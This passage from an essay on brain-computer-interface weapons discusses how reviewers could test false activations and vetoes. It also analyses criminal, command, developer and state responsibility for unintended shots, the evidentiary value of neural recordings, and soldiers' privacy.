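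Reviewers of a BCI weapon should first ask for each operator's hourly rate of false activations, with the upper end of the confidence interval, measured on the complete system during a long recording in which the operator gives no commands. Operators should spend part of that recording thinking through attacks and picturing shots, as soldiers do while they wait. Reviewers should then combine the rate with a realistic estimate of how often soldiers will fire, to work out what share of all shots would be unintended.

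Startle needs to be tested in separate trials, with the operator idle in some and about to fire in others. If the gun did not fire during 50 sudden bangs, the developer could be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about 6% of such bangs. That is a very modest standard, since roughly the same share of German police officers fired in the staged bank scene. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 bangs without a shot. Because people get used to loud noises, the developer would have to spread the trials over many operators and many days, and the result would describe the group better than any one operator.

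Reviewers should also see a demonstration of the veto. In a simulator, a gunner could give the command to fire and then see a child walk into view at varying moments before the shot. Plotting the share of shots the gunner stops against the length of the warning would show how much time the design leaves to cancel. The gunner should also be able to cancel with a physical switch, because a decoder that has just misread one brain signal may misread the next.

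Logging is the easiest of these measures to add. The system should store the raw signals, the decoder's scores and thresholds, the images on the display and the time of each event. Gielas points out that the decoder adds to the doubt that software in modern weapons already creates about what a soldier intended, and that continuous records of stress and mental workload could help show whether an action was deliberate. She also warns that such records intrude on soldiers' private mental states and could be misused. Keeping only the minute or so around each command would reduce the intrusion and still preserve most of what an investigator needs.

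A log is only limited evidence of control. A burst of neck-muscle activity recorded just before the decoder's output would suggest a flinch, but a high score for "fire" could occur whether the gunner had given the command or only pictured the shot.

Recalibration is the most awkward problem for reviewers. The December 2025 draft called for states to review any modification with a significant effect on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A decoder that an operator retrains every morning would arguably need a new review every day. No legal office could do that, so the review would have to approve a calibration procedure and a pass mark that each new decoder must reach before anyone connects it to a weapon. For a gun, the pass mark could not be the full failure limit, because testing for that would take longer than a morning.

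Gielas proposes boards that would certify military BCIs and offer money and faster approval to developers whose systems demonstrably reduce harm to civilians. No such board exists yet, though armies already use legal reviews, mandatory tests and independent checks for other weapons. Gielas also mentions prohibiting BCIs from directly controlling weapons. In 1995, states similarly banned lasers designed to blind people but not other military lasers. A ban on direct control would still allow soldiers to steer vehicles and mark images with a BCI, but its drafters would have to define "directly". They would have to decide, for example, whether the ban covers a BCI that picks the target but leaves the final press of a button to somebody else.

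## Who is responsible for a shot the operator did not intend

If a brain-controlled gun kills a civilian by mistake, investigators will have to work out who, if anyone, is to blame. To convict someone of a crime, a court usually has to find both a voluntary act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), which means criminal intent or, for some crimes, recklessness about the consequences. *Cyborg Mind* gives sneezing while driving as an example of an involuntary action that can be a defence. The sneeze may jerk the wheel, but the driver did not decide to turn it. For the same reason, a startle reflex ordinarily does not count as a voluntary act.

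White (2008), in *Brave New World*, an article in the Cornell International Law Journal, finds this requirement of an outward act in American, French and Islamic law and gives two reasons for it. Courts had no way to prove what a person was thinking, so they needed the act as evidence. It would also be unfair to punish people for thoughts they never acted on. A BCI weakens the argument from evidence, because it records brain activity at the moment of the shot, but the argument from fairness still applies.

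A gunner who fires by imagining a movement poses a further problem, because the law defines action as "willed bodily movement" and the gunner's body stays still. *When Thinking is Doing* proposes broadening that definition, and *Committing Crimes with BCIs* (2021) argues that BCI users can satisfy the act requirement. Deliberate commands must satisfy it. Otherwise, a soldier could use a BCI to murder a prisoner and escape conviction because he had not moved.

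Mental rehearsal is harder to classify than a flinch. Mehta (2025) points out in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* that a BCI may carry out an action the user only imagined, and that this action can be voluntary but unintentional. A gunner who pictures a shot has performed a deliberate mental act. If the gun then fires, a murder charge should still fail, because the gunner did not intend to shoot.

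### White's argument about brain-guided weapons

White is mainly concerned with weapons that fire before the operator has decided anything. To gain speed, a designer might have the gun fire when the operator's brain recognises an object, before the operator has worked out whether the person on the screen is a fighter or a civilian. The gun might also respond to the readiness potential, or to software that predicts the operator's next action. In each case the brain activity that triggers the shot may come before the will to move, so a prosecutor might be unable to prove that the operator performed a conscious act.

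Proving a guilty mind would be difficult too. The operator might not have intended to kill when the gun fired, and would have lost the chance to veto the shot. White fears that states would then have an incentive to develop weapons whose users nobody could punish.

Mind Hacks' *Neuroweapons, war crimes and the preconscious brain* is a blog post about White's article. One reader replied that even if the shot was not a conscious decision, the soldier consciously chose to use a device that unconscious brain activity could trigger. The reader pointed out that a bomber who uses a random trigger can still be guilty of murder.

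A driver with epilepsy is a better comparison for most soldiers than the bomber, who wants the bomb to kill. In 1956 New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of Emil Decina, who knew he was prone to seizures, drove anyway and killed four children during one. He had chosen to drive, even though the seizure was involuntary. The charge was criminal negligence, and switching on an unreliable weapon would support the same kind of charge.

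White's use of Libet's experiments is also open to dispute. The legal scholar Stephen Morse, whom White quotes, argues that the law sets its own standards of responsibility and that findings about the brain do little to change them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects Libet's assumption that people cannot start considering a veto until they are conscious of what they might veto. And if brain activity before a decision excused a BCI gunner, it would excuse anyone who pulled an ordinary trigger. These objections don't defeat White's point about the veto, because a gun that fires on early brain activity leaves the operator less time to stop the shot than a trigger would.

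### A startled drone operator

Suppose a soldier wearing an EEG headset is steering an armed drone over a street. The soldier fires the drone's gun by imagining clenched fists. A shell lands nearby, the soldier flinches, and the decoder outputs "fire". The shot kills a woman crossing the road. The army had told the soldier to expect about six false activations an hour, the rate of the implanted click detector at its faster setting.

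Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge unless another provision says otherwise. A person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The operator did not mean to fire, so a charge based on the moment of the shot should fail.

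A prosecutor could instead cite the soldier's decision to fly with the gun live, knowing its error rate. Before the court had decided any cases, White noted that earlier tribunals had accepted reckless disregard as sufficient for some war crimes. The court's judges have since read "will occur" as requiring virtual certainty, which rules out ordinary recklessness. The table shows how close different error rates come to that standard, assuming four-hour missions and one civilian death for every 100 accidental shots.

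| False activations | Chance of a civilian death on one mission | Chance of at least one death in 100 missions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 an hour | 21% | Virtually certain |
| 1 in 20 hours | 0.2% | 18% |
| 1 in a million hours | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 250,000 |

At six false activations an hour, the soldier can be almost certain that the gun will fire by mistake during the mission, but not that it will kill a civilian. A commander who sends out 100 such missions can be almost certain that both will happen. It is unclear whether a court would accept this statistical knowledge as awareness that a death "will occur".

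The soldier is at greater legal risk under national laws, which often punish recklessness or negligence. According to the research project INTERFACES, a 2018 analysis by Bublitz and colleagues concluded that BCI users will usually be responsible for harm. Using a machine that "may foreseeably produce unforeseeable consequences" is enough for negligence or recklessness. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* describes a similar view, in which BCI users are like dog owners, who are responsible for what their dogs do.

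These comparisons fit soldiers badly. Unlike a dog owner, who chose the dog, a soldier may be ordered to wear the headset and be unable to inspect the decoder. It would be fairer to ask what the soldier could have done differently. A soldier might be negligent for leaving the gun armed unnecessarily during a bombardment, or for ignoring a warning that the headset had slipped. If the army had never disclosed the error rate, the case against the soldier would be weak.

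In *Cyborg Soldiers*, Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022) note that criminal law traditionally treats people as either in control of their actions or not. That distinction could be hard to apply to some future BCIs, which may also send information into the brain, because a soldier might be unable to tell a computer's recommendation from their own thoughts. The drone operator's headset only reads signals, so it does not raise this problem.

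### The commander

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their control. It applies if they knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power. This rule leaves a gap in the drone case, because if the soldier committed no crime, the commander did not fail to prevent one.

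Article 25 also covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that person is not criminally responsible. A commander could be convicted on this basis only if they themselves had intent and knowledge. A commander who kept sending out the drones after several civilian deaths would be much easier to convict than one who had trusted a favourable test report.

White proposes widening command responsibility to cover people who approve weapons that create an unreasonable risk of war crimes. These people could include senior officers and civilian developers who have seen classified data on a weapon's accuracy. This would put the blame on people who could have prevented the deaths. But Article 22 requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy, so states would probably have to amend the treaty. In the meantime, a court martial could often punish a careless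 commander for neglect of duty without proving a war crime.

Brain monitoring could expand what a commander "should have known". Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest that data streamed from soldiers' brains might warn of an impending violation. In the drone case, the warning might be a run of "fire" scores just below the threshold as the shelling began. A commander who saw these scores and left the gun armed would have a poor defence against a charge of negligence. Unfortunately, this liability also gives commanders a reason not to collect the data.

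Lubell and Al-Khateeb add that commanders who could change a soldier's actions by stimulating the brain might be as responsible as if they had given a direct order.

### The developer

The Rome Statute also covers people who supply the means for a crime, but only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A company that tried to make its decoder ignore flinches had no such purpose. White cites the postwar conviction of the suppliers of Zyklon B, who knew that the Nazis were using the gas to kill people. Their case is very different from that of a developer who knows only that a decoder sometimes fails.

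White hopes the threat of prosecution would encourage engineers to build more accurate weapons. The threat might also discourage them from measuring how often their weapons fail.

A claim for compensation fits the developer's role better. *AI as IA* (2025) recommends holding BCI manufacturers liable when a device malfunctions and the user clearly bears no responsibility. In the United States, however, a 1988 Supreme Court decision protects military contractors from many claims over defective designs. The protection applies only if the equipment matches reasonably precise specifications that the government approved and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about. A developer who wants this protection therefore has good reason to disclose the false-activation rate. That disclosure would also make it hard for the army to claim that accidental shots were unforeseeable.

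### The state

Under the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Intent matters only if that obligation requires it. The Rome Statute does not change this responsibility, whatever happens to the individuals involved.

In the drone case, the shot is easy to attribute to the state, because the soldier and the commander both belong to its armed forces, but it is harder to show that the state breached a legal duty. The ban on directing attacks at civilians may not cover a shot that nobody directed. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians is a more promising basis for a claim, because the army flew the drone over a street in use, knowing that its gun fired by mistake several times an hour. The state could therefore owe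 compensation even if no individual had committed a crime.

States also sometimes pay without admitting a breach. In 1988 the crew of a US warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but did not accept legal liability.

### What the recordings could prove

Morse observed that courts almost never have direct evidence of what was happening in a defendant's brain at the time of a crime. White replies that a brain-controlled weapon would probably provide it.

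The decoder's output alone cannot establish whether the operator intended the shot. An entry reading "fire" shows that the software classified the signals as a command, and the court has to decide whether that classification was correct. A high confidence score is weak evidence that it was, since decoders can give high scores to patterns that were not in their training data. Running the recording through the same decoder again would probably repeat any mistake.

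The raw signals are more useful because experts can examine them without relying on the decoder. Suppose investigators begin by thinking a flinch and a deliberate command equally likely. If a burst of neck-muscle activity accompanies 80% of flinches and 20% of deliberate commands, finding one raises the probability of a flinch to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

The result would leave plenty of reasonable doubt about the soldier's guilt, but it would not prove that the soldier flinched. Even if the soldier did flinch at a shell, they could still have meant to fire a moment later.

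Confirmation logs could be the best evidence, particularly if the gun also needed a physical switch. If the soldier pressed the switch two seconds after the bang and held it for a second, a flinch would be an unlikely explanation. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) argues that people must be able to recognise and confirm decoded content as their own before it enters systems of responsibility. The images on the display matter too, because deliberately shooting someone mistaken for a fighter is different from knowingly shooting a civilian.

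Even perfect signals might not settle who is responsible in some cases. *AI as IA* asks whether tracing a harmful command to a user's brain would automatically make that person fully responsible. It would not if the user were a soldier who had only been rehearsing a shot and the rehearsal produced the same signals as a command.

The soldier's own account is useful but unreliable. In interviews reported in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, users' sense of having caused an action depended partly on whether the machine did what they had in mind. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* notes that BCI users tend to deny responsibility for unsuccessful or harmful actions. After a civilian's death, a soldier might sincerely deny having given a command, whether or not the denial was true.

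### Soldiers' privacy

The same recordings could expose a soldier's fatigue, stress or signs of epilepsy. *Warfare at the speed of thought* (Gielas, 2025) calls for careful consent procedures to guard against surveillance and coercion. But consent means little if a soldier who refuses the headset could lose a posting or a promotion.

White thinks a defendant before the International Criminal Court could probably refuse to hand over incriminating brain data, because the Rome Statute protects the accused from having to testify or confess guilt. That protection may not help a soldier whose army already has the recording.

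Medical researchers face a similar conflict. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) recommends that speech BCIs minimize continuous recording and decode on the device where feasible, so that raw brain activity does not have to go to a central server. It also recommends confidence signals and a clear account of how the system produced its output, both of which would help an investigator.

If the system kept raw signals only from around each shot, it could still store the decoder's scores from the rest of the mission. Investigators could then see whether the decoder had repeatedly come close to firing, and the scores would reveal much less about the soldier than the raw signals would.

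The army should not be the only keeper of these records, because they might show that it fielded a dangerous weapon. An independent body could hold an encrypted copy and release it only to investigate a death or serious injury. The soldier's lawyer would need the same access as the prosecutor, since the recording might contain the only evidence that the soldier flinched.
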